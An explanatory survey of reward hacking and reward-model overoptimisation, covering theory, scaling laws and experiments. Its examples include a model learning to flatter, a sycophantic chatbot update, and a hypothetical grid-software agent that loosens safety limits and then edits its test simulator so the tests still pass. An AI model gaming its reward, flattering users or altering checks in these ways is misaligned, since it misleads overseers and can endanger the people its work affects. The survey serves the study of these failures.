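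For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward forms an unhackable pair with at least one reward that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. The proof gradually changes one reward into another that reverses its preference between some two policies. The change must pass through a reward that gives those two policies equal value, and it can avoid the trivial rewards. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects a small oversight in the theorem, which requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on a single line. With only two policies, for instance, a second reward can only rank them as the first does, reverse the ranking or tie them, so every unhackable pair is equivalent or trivial.

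This result guarantees that a suitable learned reward exists, but constructing it starts from the true reward, which the designers don't have. The result also fails if the agent can randomise. For example, under the learned reward that counts the attic and the bedroom, a robot that cleans only the attic, on six days out of ten, earns 0.6 a day, while a robot that cleans only the kitchen every day earns 0. Their true rewards are 0.6 and 1 a day, respectively.

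Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers should use reward learning to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validate the policy itself before deploying it. They also accept that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a pair of learned and true rewards as hackable if any behaviour has a low learned reward and a high true one, even behaviour that training would never find. A dishwashing robot might solve climate change and get no learned reward for it, but this is no reason to worry about its dishwashing. Hackable rewards could go wrong, but the theorem doesn't give the probability that they will.

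### How training comes to take a harmful step

When the two rewards are close, the harmful step earns little learned reward. With an angle of 10° between the arrows, it earns only about 9% as much as an equally long step straight along the learned arrow, so an optimiser free to step in any direction would not take it. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* how training ends up taking such steps anyway. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

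Their explanation uses the same visit counts, called occupancy measures. Each policy's counts give a point. Every policy's point is a weighted average of the deterministic policies' points, so together the points fill a polytope, a solid shape with flat faces. A policy is on a face when it never takes some action, and it can't move past that face because no action can have a probability below zero.

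A small case makes the picture concrete. Suppose a language model receives two kinds of request equally often. When a user asks for code, the model writes working code with probability p and broken code otherwise. When a user asks for an opinion of a plan, it flatters with probability q and is candid otherwise. The polytope is then a square, with p along one side and q along the other. Both rewards give 3 for working code. The learned reward gives 1 for flattery, because raters enjoyed it, while the true reward gives −1. For one request of each kind,

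learned reward = 3p + q

true reward = 3p − q

Training starts in the middle of the square, with a policy that chooses at random. Steepest ascent moves in whichever available direction raises the learned reward fastest, and Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to follow roughly this path. At first the path runs straight along the learned arrow, so p rises three times as fast as q. The two arrows are 37° apart, and any angle below 90° guarantees that the true reward rises on this first stretch. The model becomes more flattering, but the gains in code outweigh the harm.

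When p reaches 1, the model writes working code every time, and the path has hit a side of the square. Only q can still rise, so the path turns and follows that side, and all further gains in learned reward come from flattery.

| Stage | p | q | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Path reaches the side | 1 | 0.67 | 3.67 | 2.33 |
| End of training | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

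The error in the learned reward was present from the start and did not grow. It came to dominate because the model had already made the improvements that raised both the learned and the true reward.

A turn at a face can make the true reward start to fall only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the learned reward and a line pointing straight out through the face. In the example, these angles are 37° and 18°. A more accurate learned reward makes the first angle smaller, so the true reward can start to fall at fewer faces. A real polytope has many faces, and the path turns again at each one it meets. After each turn, the learned reward rises no faster per unit of distance than before, and usually more slowly, because the path is at a wider angle to the learned arrow. Later turns are therefore riskier, and Karwowski and colleagues use the slowdown to derive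 a rule for stopping early.

They also measured how often the true reward rises and then falls. Their environments were small and artificial: grids, some with a cliff that the agent could slip off, branching trees, and random networks of up to 512 states. In each, they drew two random rewards, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten learned rewards. They then optimised each learned reward more and more strongly. The true reward rose and later fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points.

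That percentage depends on which tasks and rewards the researchers sampled, and it counts small drops as well as large ones, so it is not an estimate of how often this happens when commercial models are trained. But it does show that the effect can occur without deliberate design, since about a fifth of these ordinary learned rewards failed.

### Worse than before training

In the flattery example, the final policy is worse than it was when the path turned but better than it was at the start. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, would not call this reward hacking. They want a definition that covers only learned rewards people would actually choose and specifies how bad the result has to be. The stricter definition does neither, because it classes almost every imperfect reward as hackable, from a nearly perfect one to the exact negative of the true reward. Optimising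 the negative would produce terrible behaviour, but nobody would pick it as a measure of success.

Their definition requires the learned reward to correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a reward earns less true reward than the reference policy. The learned reward is hackable if this happens with a policy that is optimal for it.

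If the random starting policy is the reference, the two rewards in the flattery example have a correlation of 0.82. Training raises the true reward from 1 to 2, so the learned reward isn't hackable in this sense. If flattery does more damage and has a true reward of −5, the correlation is still positive, at 0.43, but training lowers the true reward from −1 to −2, which counts as reward hacking.

One of their test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars try to improve the flow of traffic on a motorway. The true reward is the negative of everyone's total commuting time, and average speed stands in for the learned reward. A person wrote this reward by hand, but the definition treats hand-written and fitted rewards alike. In ordinary human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But when the self-driving cars were optimised for average speed, they blocked the slip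 roads. Traffic on the motorway moved freely, while drivers on the slip roads waited indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in all five environments they tried. The table gives median true rewards, which are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Reference policy | Optimised for the learned reward | Optimised for the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
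| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Chat model | 16.37 | 9.16 | not run |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

For the chat model, the researchers used a larger reward model in place of the true reward. They did not train on it directly because they found that a policy could hack it too, given enough optimisation.

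A learned reward can meet the correlation condition and still fail, because the condition places no limit on errors in situations that the reference policy never reaches. A reward model that accurately predicts judgements of the reference policy's own behaviour will usually meet the condition. Human drivers, for example, hardly ever stop permanently on a slip road, so the data that made speed look like a good measure contained almost nothing about that behaviour. The definition also suggests a remedy, a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence that keeps the trained policy close to the situations the reference policy visits.

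Under this definition, whether an agent counts as a reward hacker depends on the reference policy. A bad reference policy is easy to beat, so an agent may miss most of the achievable true reward, or flatter every user, without counting as a reward hacker. The stricter definition is suited to deciding whether developers can raise a learned reward without checking the results, which they almost never can. To judge whether they would have been better off not training at all, developers can use the definition based on correlation.

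### When the result is a catastrophe

An engineer who notices the blocked slip roads can change the reward and train again. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask under what conditions the damage would be much worse. In their model, designers have a true reward for every outcome, meaning a whole course of future events. They give the agent a learned reward, also defined on outcomes, before it knows anything about its environment. The agent then learns the environment completely and chooses the policy with the highest expected learned reward.

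They define catastrophe by comparison with an uninformed policy, which reflects no knowledge of the environment or of what people want. For example, an untrained robot with random settings would fall over and lie there, neither helping nor harming anyone. The best average result from such a policy is called the contemporary value because it roughly represents the world before anyone deploys the agent.

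An uninformed reward also reflects no knowledge of what people want, but here a highly capable agent pursues it with full knowledge of the environment. A robot that maximised the output of a random neural network might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. The best average result from such a reward is the primordial value, which Marklund and colleagues take to be close to zero and far below the contemporary value. They set a safety threshold between the two and call anything below it catastrophic. (The same authors measure catastrophe against slightly different baselines in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026).)

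Their main theorem gives the least information that the learned reward must contain about the true one if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × KL(V ‖ v)

V is the safety threshold and v is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. The KL term is the divergence, in bits, between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities V and v. It grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Each outcome has some probability that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might be in, and p is the highest of these averages.

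A simplified case shows where the factor 1/p comes from. Suppose every outcome belongs to one of a million groups, and the environment will make just one group reachable. The designers don't know which one, but the agent will find out and pick the reachable outcome with the highest learned reward. To guarantee a safe choice whichever group is reachable, the designers need some information about each of the million groups, so that the learned reward ranks a safe outcome highest in every one.

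For example, if V = 0.5 and v = 0.01, the KL term is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the designers must supply at least 2.3 billion bits. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit, so designers relying only on such comparisons would need over two billion of them. Collecting that many would be extremely expensive, though not unthinkable.

Marklund and colleagues consider far larger numbers. They suggest that, for a coding agent that maintains a company's software, specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and a sufficient contingency plan might list millions or billions of outcomes. For the KL term alone to reach a terabyte, v would have to be a decimal with trillions of zeros after the point. That is conceivable if we count every possible sequence of logs and data as an outcome, since nearly all of them are noise. But nobody has measured v or p for a real system, so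 we know from the theorem what the danger depends on, but not how large it is.

A hypothetical agent that maintains an electricity grid's software illustrates the danger. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The grid now has fewer outages but is much closer to a catastrophic blackout. The designers could easily forbid this trick once they had thought of it, but they would also have to think of all the others.

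### Less optimisation can be better

In this model, the agent's competence is what makes it dangerous, so weakening the agent can improve the outcome. Marklund and colleagues limit the agent with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the best uninformed policies, much as developers keep a language model close to its reference policy. They prove that, however few bits the designers can supply, some learned reward that needs no more than that many bits will beat the contemporary value when optimised at the right strength. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, requires only finite sets of policies and outcomes, and some chance that the uninformed policies differ in true value.

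The proof uses a learned reward that is a scaled-down copy of the true reward plus random noise. The noise has no preferred direction, so a little optimisation raises the true reward on average. Further optimisation may not, because the agent increasingly selects outcomes whose learned reward is high because of the noise.

The theorem shows only that some helpful learned reward exists, and the gain may be tiny. It does not guarantee that moderate training helps. The noise in the proof is also independent of the true reward, whereas human feedback often has consistent biases. If a learned reward favours flattery, for example, training on it may do harm from the first step.

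The theorem also doesn't identify where to stop optimising. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers cannot locate the breaking point in advance, and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a principled limit on optimisation. But under the geometric account, developers who know the largest possible angle between the learned and true rewards can calculate a safe place to stop, although they will often stop too soon. Without such a bound, Maier and colleagues are right that developers would be guessing.

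### The assumptions behind the catastrophe theorem

The strongest assumption is that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing one gives no information about the others. Reward models are useful because this is false. Someone who objects to one blackout, for example, will object to the next. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known categories. All outcomes in a category have the same true reward, and rewards are independent only across categories. The bound keeps its form, but p now describes how easily the agent can reach the most accessible category.

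They argue that this barely helps, because similar outcomes should be about equally reachable. In their calculation, the outcomes in a category are either all reachable or all out of reach, so p stays as small as before. Much of the argument depends on this step, which is open to doubt. Suppose instead that a category contains five billion outcomes, each independently reachable with a probability of one in a billion. The probability that the agent can reach at least one of them is then above 99%, and the factor 1/p falls from a billion to about 1. "The grid runs normally today" is a broad category like this, and a capable agent could almost always reach some outcome in it.

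The theorem also assumes that the range of reachable outcomes carries no information about what people want. But people have long arranged the world to suit themselves, so the outcomes an agent can easily reach today are probably better than a random sample. Ordinary behaviour can still be safe under this assumption, because the assumption concerns only which outcomes are reachable, not which policy leads to which outcome.

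The agent in the theorem knows its environment perfectly and maximises its learned reward exactly. Developers usually stop training long before that point and deploy a model with fixed parameters. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a system isn't explicitly optimising anything after deployment. Their theorem doesn't address whether it might behave as though it were.

Finally, the designers get only one chance to specify the reward, while real developers routinely revise theirs. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days. The bound is large because the designers must specify the reward before they know which outcomes the agent can reach, and revision removes that requirement. In the case with a million groups, designers who could wait to see which group was reachable would need to identify one safe outcome instead of a million. Marklund and colleagues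 agree that a reward updated during use should do better, since people can react to what the agent does and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, but they leave open under what conditions this would prevent a catastrophe.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, a learned reward repaired with feedback is not hackable by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, meaning that an optimal policy for the repaired reward does at least as well as the reference policy.

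How much protection comes from revising the reward depends on when designers find the error. The engineers in the grid example are safe if they notice the loosened limits before a fault occurs, and if the agent hasn't altered the logs they use to check. The developers of a sycophantic chatbot had millions of conversations in which to discover their mistake, but the grid engineers might not learn that their reward was wrong until there is a blackout.

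## How far a learned reward can be optimised before results get worse

Suppose a language model can answer a prompt in three ways. A is a good answer, B is passable, and C is a rare, bad answer that the reward model scores far too highly.

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.499 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.001 | −1 | 3 |

By ordinary tests this reward model looks excellent. It is exactly right about 999 of every 1,000 responses that the reference policy writes, and its mean squared error is only 0.001 × 4² = 0.016. The optimal policy π* weights each response by exp(learned reward/β), so lowering β changes the results as follows:

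| β | Probability of C | KL divergence (nats) | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ (no training) | 0.1% | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 7.4% | 0.35 | 1.02 | 0.73 |
| 0.25 | 84% | 5.42 | 2.67 | −0.69 |

At first, probability moves mostly from B to A, which is an improvement. But C's weight grows much faster than A's, rising by a factor of 8,100 between β = 1 and β = 0.25, while A's rises by a factor of 20. The true reward peaks at about 0.80, near β = 0.85, and then falls far below its starting point. The learned reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that would think the agent was steadily improving.

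### Measuring the curve with a gold model

Drawing this curve for a real language model requires measuring the true reward at many levels of optimisation, and human labels are too expensive for that. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to score 100,000 pairs of responses and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as the better one. They trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and scored the results with the gold model.

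The gold reward rose and then fell, both for best-of-n sampling and for reinforcement learning. Two formulas describe the curves. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, then

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b × ln d)

where the starting policy scores 0, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold reward rises and b how strongly the errors pull it back down. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = a/2b, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence in nats. For reinforcement learning the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). That formula can't be right very close to the start, where it gives the curve an infinite slope.

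A curve with two adjustable constants can fit many datasets, so the best-of-n formula's success in predicting new results is more convincing than its original fit. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran an experiment with n up to 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula still matched the results. They found no satisfactory formula for the learned reward, which is a drawback because the learned reward is the one a developer can observe.

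Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both while true reward was rising and while it was falling. The same number of nats can therefore mean different amounts of optimisation. The three-response example shows one way this can happen. Best-of-16 uses only the ranking of the scores, so however high C's score is, it picks C only when C is among the 16 samples, which happens 1.6% of the time. At a divergence of 0.71 nats, best-of-16 has a true reward of 0.97. Exponential weighting depends on how high C's score is, and its true reward at the same divergence is only about 0.61. Best-of-n still fails when n is large enough, and with n = 1,000 it picks C 63% of the time. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, however, reinforcement learning reached the higher peak, so best-of-n isn't always the safer choice.

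*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists three alternatives to a rise followed by a fall: the true reward may keep improving, decline from the start, or decline first and improve later.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave better results. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same value of a for all sizes, while b fell smoothly as the reward model grew, roughly with the logarithm of its number of parameters. With a larger reward model, results improved no faster at first but kept improving under more optimisation before they got worse.

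More comparisons also helped once there were more than about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size predicted the gold model's preferences little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same ones gave no improvement.

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started from a better position, but both peaked at almost the same divergence. The gap between learned and gold reward was also nearly the same. They tested only these two sizes, so they could easily have missed a trend.

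The reinforcement learning formula also gives an estimate of what developers gain by collecting fresh comparisons and refitting the reward model as they go. Suppose they cover the distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model that has the same a and b. If the distances simply add up, the final gold reward is

k × (d/k) × (a − b × ln(d/k)) = d × (a − b × ln d + b × ln k)

so k rounds add b × d × ln k. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. The estimate must fail for very large k, because it promises unlimited gains from ever shorter rounds, and the experiments did not test it.

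### The same curve without a reward model

Some training methods skip the separate reward model. They start from the formula for the optimal policy and solve it for the reward:

learned reward = β × ln(π/π₀) + a constant for each prompt

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy to predict the labellers' choices. The policy serves as its own reward model, and training needs no new samples from the policy.

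Direct alignment algorithms such as DPO can still overoptimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven penalty strengths, and GPT-4 judged how often the model's summary beat the human-written one. Win rates rose and then fell as the divergence grew. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest hardly got worse under IPO. With weak penalties, most runs were at their best a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data, so repeated exposure to the same comparisons can't explain the decline. Rafailov and colleagues attribute it to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. The loss depends only on responses in the dataset, so many policies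 with the same loss differ in how much probability they give to other responses.

Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted them about equally well. The evidence that win rates rise and then fall is therefore much stronger than the evidence for either formula.

### Noise alone cannot cause a decline

The simplest account of the gap between learned and true reward is that the learned reward equals the true reward plus random noise. If the two are independent and normally distributed, and the noise averages zero, then among responses with learned reward u

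average true reward = m + (u − m) × Var(true) / [Var(true) + Var(noise)]

where m is the average reward before selection. Selecting for a high score selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise, in proportion to their variances. If the true reward has variance 1 and the noise 0.25, a response that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1.6 points better. Statisticians know this as regression to the mean, and Gao and colleagues call it regressional Goodhart.

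The same assumptions explain why the square root of the divergence appears in the formulas. Exponential weighting shifts a normal distribution without changing its shape, and a shift of s produces a divergence of s²/(2σ²) nats, where σ is the standard deviation. At a divergence of K nats, the learned reward has therefore risen by σ√(2K). In the example, the true reward rises by 80% of that.

This kind of error makes results fall short of the reward model's predictions, but it never makes more optimisation harmful, because the fraction in the formula is always positive. It therefore cannot fully explain why the gold reward fell in the experiments. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may give higher scores to longer answers without limit. Optimisation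 then keeps lengthening answers well after the extra length stops helping readers. In the three-response example, C is truly bad and also has a large error, a combination that independent noise would produce only by chance.

### Errors with heavy tails

How far a learned reward can safely be optimised also depends on the size of its rare errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that when the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an enormous learned reward while staying almost identical to the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct) as t grows. Financial returns are a standard example, whereas normal distributions are light-tailed.

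Imagine a policy that tries to raise its average learned reward by 10 purely through errors. It can do this by producing responses with an error above t with probability 10/t. The cost in divergence depends on how rare these responses were under the reference policy:

| Reference policy's chance of an error above t | Cost at t = 1,000 | Cost at t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| e^(−t) (light tail) | 9.9 nats | 10 nats |
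| 1/t³ (heavy tail) | 0.15 nats | 0.0003 nats |

With the light tail, the policy diverges from the reference by about 10 nats whichever errors it uses, but with the heavy tail it can keep reducing the divergence by misbehaving more rarely and more extremely. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed learned reward, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average learned reward with an arbitrarily small divergence. A policy that close to the reference behaves almost identically, so if the true reward is light-tailed, it ends up no higher than before training. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, although the result doesn't show the true reward getting worse.

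The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. An agent that learns by sampling its own behaviour would have to produce a one-in-a-billion response by chance before it could learn to repeat it. Kwa and colleagues agree that the outcome depends on how training unfolds. Developers can also rule the problem out by capping the reward, but this has a drawback if the true reward is itself heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

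A different penalty also helps. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that give more weight to responses whose probability has risen by a large factor. The member of order 2 is ln(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence that Laidlaw and colleagues recommend. In the heavy-tailed row of the table, it is about 11.5 nats at t = 1,000 and 18.4 at t = 1,000,000, so the penalty now rises as misbehaviour becomes rarer and more extreme. Zhang and colleagues prove that limiting the Rényi divergence keeps the learned reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. In their experiments, the learned reward also tracked the gold reward better than under a KL penalty.

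Kwa and colleagues examined whether the errors of real reward models are heavy-tailed, using two open models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model, Starling 7B, scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. So did the smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify.

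Since sampling rarely reaches the extremes, a search was also run for token sequences that Starling scores as highly as possible. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and its probability under the chat model was about e^(−1340). A policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. It is reassuring that so much divergence would gain so little reward, although the search covered only a tiny part of the space of possible sequences.

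### Light tails are not enough

Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises the true reward without bound if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit. The decline in Gao's experiments is therefore puzzling if those reward models were also light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors were not independent of the true reward.

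They give an example in which this is enough to cause trouble. The true reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The learned reward equals the true reward for responses whose true reward is more than 1 from the mean. For the rest, it adds normal noise with mean 0 and variance 4. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward.

If we keep only responses whose learned reward exceeds 1, their average true reward is about 0.74. Raising the threshold to 3 lowers that average to 0.34, because few responses are truly that good and most of those that pass are mediocre ones that scored high by chance. At very high thresholds the average rises back towards 1, rather than falling to 0 as the paper claims, but it never becomes large. The average can fall like this even when the reward model is unbiased, if it is less reliable about mediocre responses than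 about excellent ones. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the theory to errors that depend on the true reward.

### How much improvement the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a divergence budget of K nats, the best achievable improvement in true reward grows roughly as

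√min(log M, K)

In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. The reference policy chooses among the suitable responses without any knowledge of their rewards, so it earns the average. The trained policy may use the comparisons in any way it likes, and its improvement is at most

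σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The proof derives separate limits from K and M. As in the discussion of noise above, moving K nats away from a policy chosen independently of the rewards can gain at most σ√(2K). For the second limit, M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one gives only the mean reward on average. At best, the policy picks the best of the 2pM, and the best of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean.

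To show that a policy can come close to these limits, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair. This uses M comparisons and gives a full ranking when the labels are reliable. The policy then picks the top-ranked suitable response, or the top of a random subset if the budget is small. Ranking only √(2M) responses instead of 2M loses little, because taking the square root of a number only halves its logarithm. Noisy labels lower the constant in front but don't change the rule.

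Because of the logarithm, the possible improvement grows slowly with more data. If every response suited every prompt, 600 comparisons would allow an improvement of at most 3.8 standard deviations, and 300,000 would allow at most 5.2. When data is the bottleneck, doubling the improvement requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

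Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The gold model labelled up to 300,000 pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts. For each amount of data they trained a reward model, ran best-of-n with n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold reward along the way. They then fitted four possible growth rules to the peaks of ten reward models. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit:

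| Growth rule | R² for the 0.6-billion model, noiseless labels |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The evidence for the square root of the logarithm over the plain logarithm is weaker. The square root fitted significantly better for the two larger reward models with noiseless labels, but when noise reversed about a third of the labels, the plain logarithm fitted the smallest model slightly better. The rule also held when exponential weighting replaced best-of-n.

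The practical advice is to let the divergence budget grow in line with log(pM). A smaller budget wastes information in the comparisons, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. By this rule, ten times as much data justifies 2.3 more nats. The rule is less useful for setting the initial budget, because nobody knows p for a real dataset and a nat of reinforcement learning achieves less than a nat of best-of-n. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with trained policies to future work.

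Their formula also levels off where Gao's curves fall. It assumes an ideal reward model, which gives every response its expected true reward given the data. A response that no comparison covers gets an average score, so optimisation doesn't push the policy towards it. Actual reward models extrapolate to such responses and sometimes score them very highly, as with response C. Pessimistic scoring and ensembles of reward models are meant to reduce these overestimates.

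### What a KL penalty can do

A KL penalty can stop a policy near the peak of the curve, but there is little evidence that it raises the peak. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, policies trained with it had a higher learned reward at a given divergence from the starting policy, but no measurable advantage in gold reward. The penalty therefore had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

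*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model against a 14-billion-parameter AI judge, with penalty weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. According to a stronger judge, all the policies hacked the reward to a similar degree.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty for moving away from the reference policy "a last-resort hedge" because it doesn't correct the reward. The penalty holds back good changes as well as bad ones. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), raising the penalty's coefficient to 0.3 cut accuracy from 98% to 82% in training with an automatic checker. Staying close to the reference policy helps only if that policy's mix of behaviour is better than what training would otherwise reach.

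Some developers now train without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two families of open models, as examples. Models trained to reason at length may need to move far from where they started, and their reward often comes from a checker rather than a learned reward model. Their success is therefore weak evidence that a learned reward is safe to optimise without the penalty.

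### What gold models cannot show about people

Experiments with a gold model measure how far one network's scores differ from another's. They don't measure any gap between the gold model's scores and what people want, which Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of their work. If the people whose ratings trained a gold model favoured flattery, the model will score flattery highly, and its scores will keep rising as the policy grows more flattering.

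Researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the reward models trained on its labels. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this difference in size represents the fact that human preferences are too complex for a network to capture fully. But size doesn't make the two models' mistakes independent. The models often have similar architectures and training text, and when both overrate the same bad response, the experiment records no error. The policies in Gao's study were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and the study warns that its formulas may break down for models that can.

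Gold models can be unreliable on the responses that matter here, those that optimisation has made unusual. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a gold model with 32 billion parameters to predict which of two Reddit stories had more votes. It was right 79% of the time on stories written by people, but that doesn't show it is as accurate on stories written by a heavily optimised model.

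The gold model then labelled data for two kinds of smaller AI judge. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the gold model more often than those that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the gold model gave higher scores to the policies trained by judges that answered immediately. With judges and policies of 4 billion parameters, the policy trained by the judge that answered immediately peaked at 961 on an Elo scale like the one used in chess. The policy trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and later fell to 501. A limited follow-up that used a different model to score the policies was inconclusive, so Raychev and colleagues present the ranking as conditional on their gold model. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so reasoning may not be the cause.

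Settings tuned with simulated annotators may not carry over to human feedback, even when the simulation reproduces the pattern of overoptimisation. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) describes simulated annotators that agree well with human ones and reproduce this pattern. The suitable KL coefficients still differed from those for human feedback, partly because the reward models' scores had a different scale.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a series of policies against one reward model at different penalty strengths, and human labellers compared the resulting summaries with ones written by people. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. At about 250 nats, the summary of a post by a man who wanted to learn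 gymnastics kept the rough gist but began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". The rise and fall in quality is therefore not an artefact of gold models, although one summarisation task can't show where quality peaks in others.

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, try to forecast the human curve before any optimisation takes place. They prove that for a small divergence K, the improvement in human ratings is approximately

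A × √K + B × K

This has the same form as Gao's best-of-n formula, but here the constants come from data collected in advance. A is √2 times the covariance between the learned reward and the human rating, divided by the standard deviation of the learned reward. B measures how the relationship changes among high-scoring items, and a negative B means the improvement is starting to level off. Estimating both requires a few hundred items, each rated by at least two people.

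Giving more weight to high-scoring news summaries raised the average human rating by 0.215 at a divergence of 0.10 nats, and the forecast was off by 0.017 on average. But Choi and colleagues checked their main results only up to 0.10 nats, and even best-of-2 sampling reaches 0.19. They also reweighted existing texts instead of training a model. When they trained one with DPO, using a second reward model in place of human raters, it improved only about half as much as ideal reweighting would have at the same divergence.

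## How agents exploit reward models and AI judges

A security researcher attacks a machine learning model by searching for inputs that make it fail. Reinforcement learning runs the same kind of search on a reward model, because it reinforces whatever scores high, including responses that scored high by mistake. Nobody intends an attack, and the search can work even if the policy has no information that a reward model exists.

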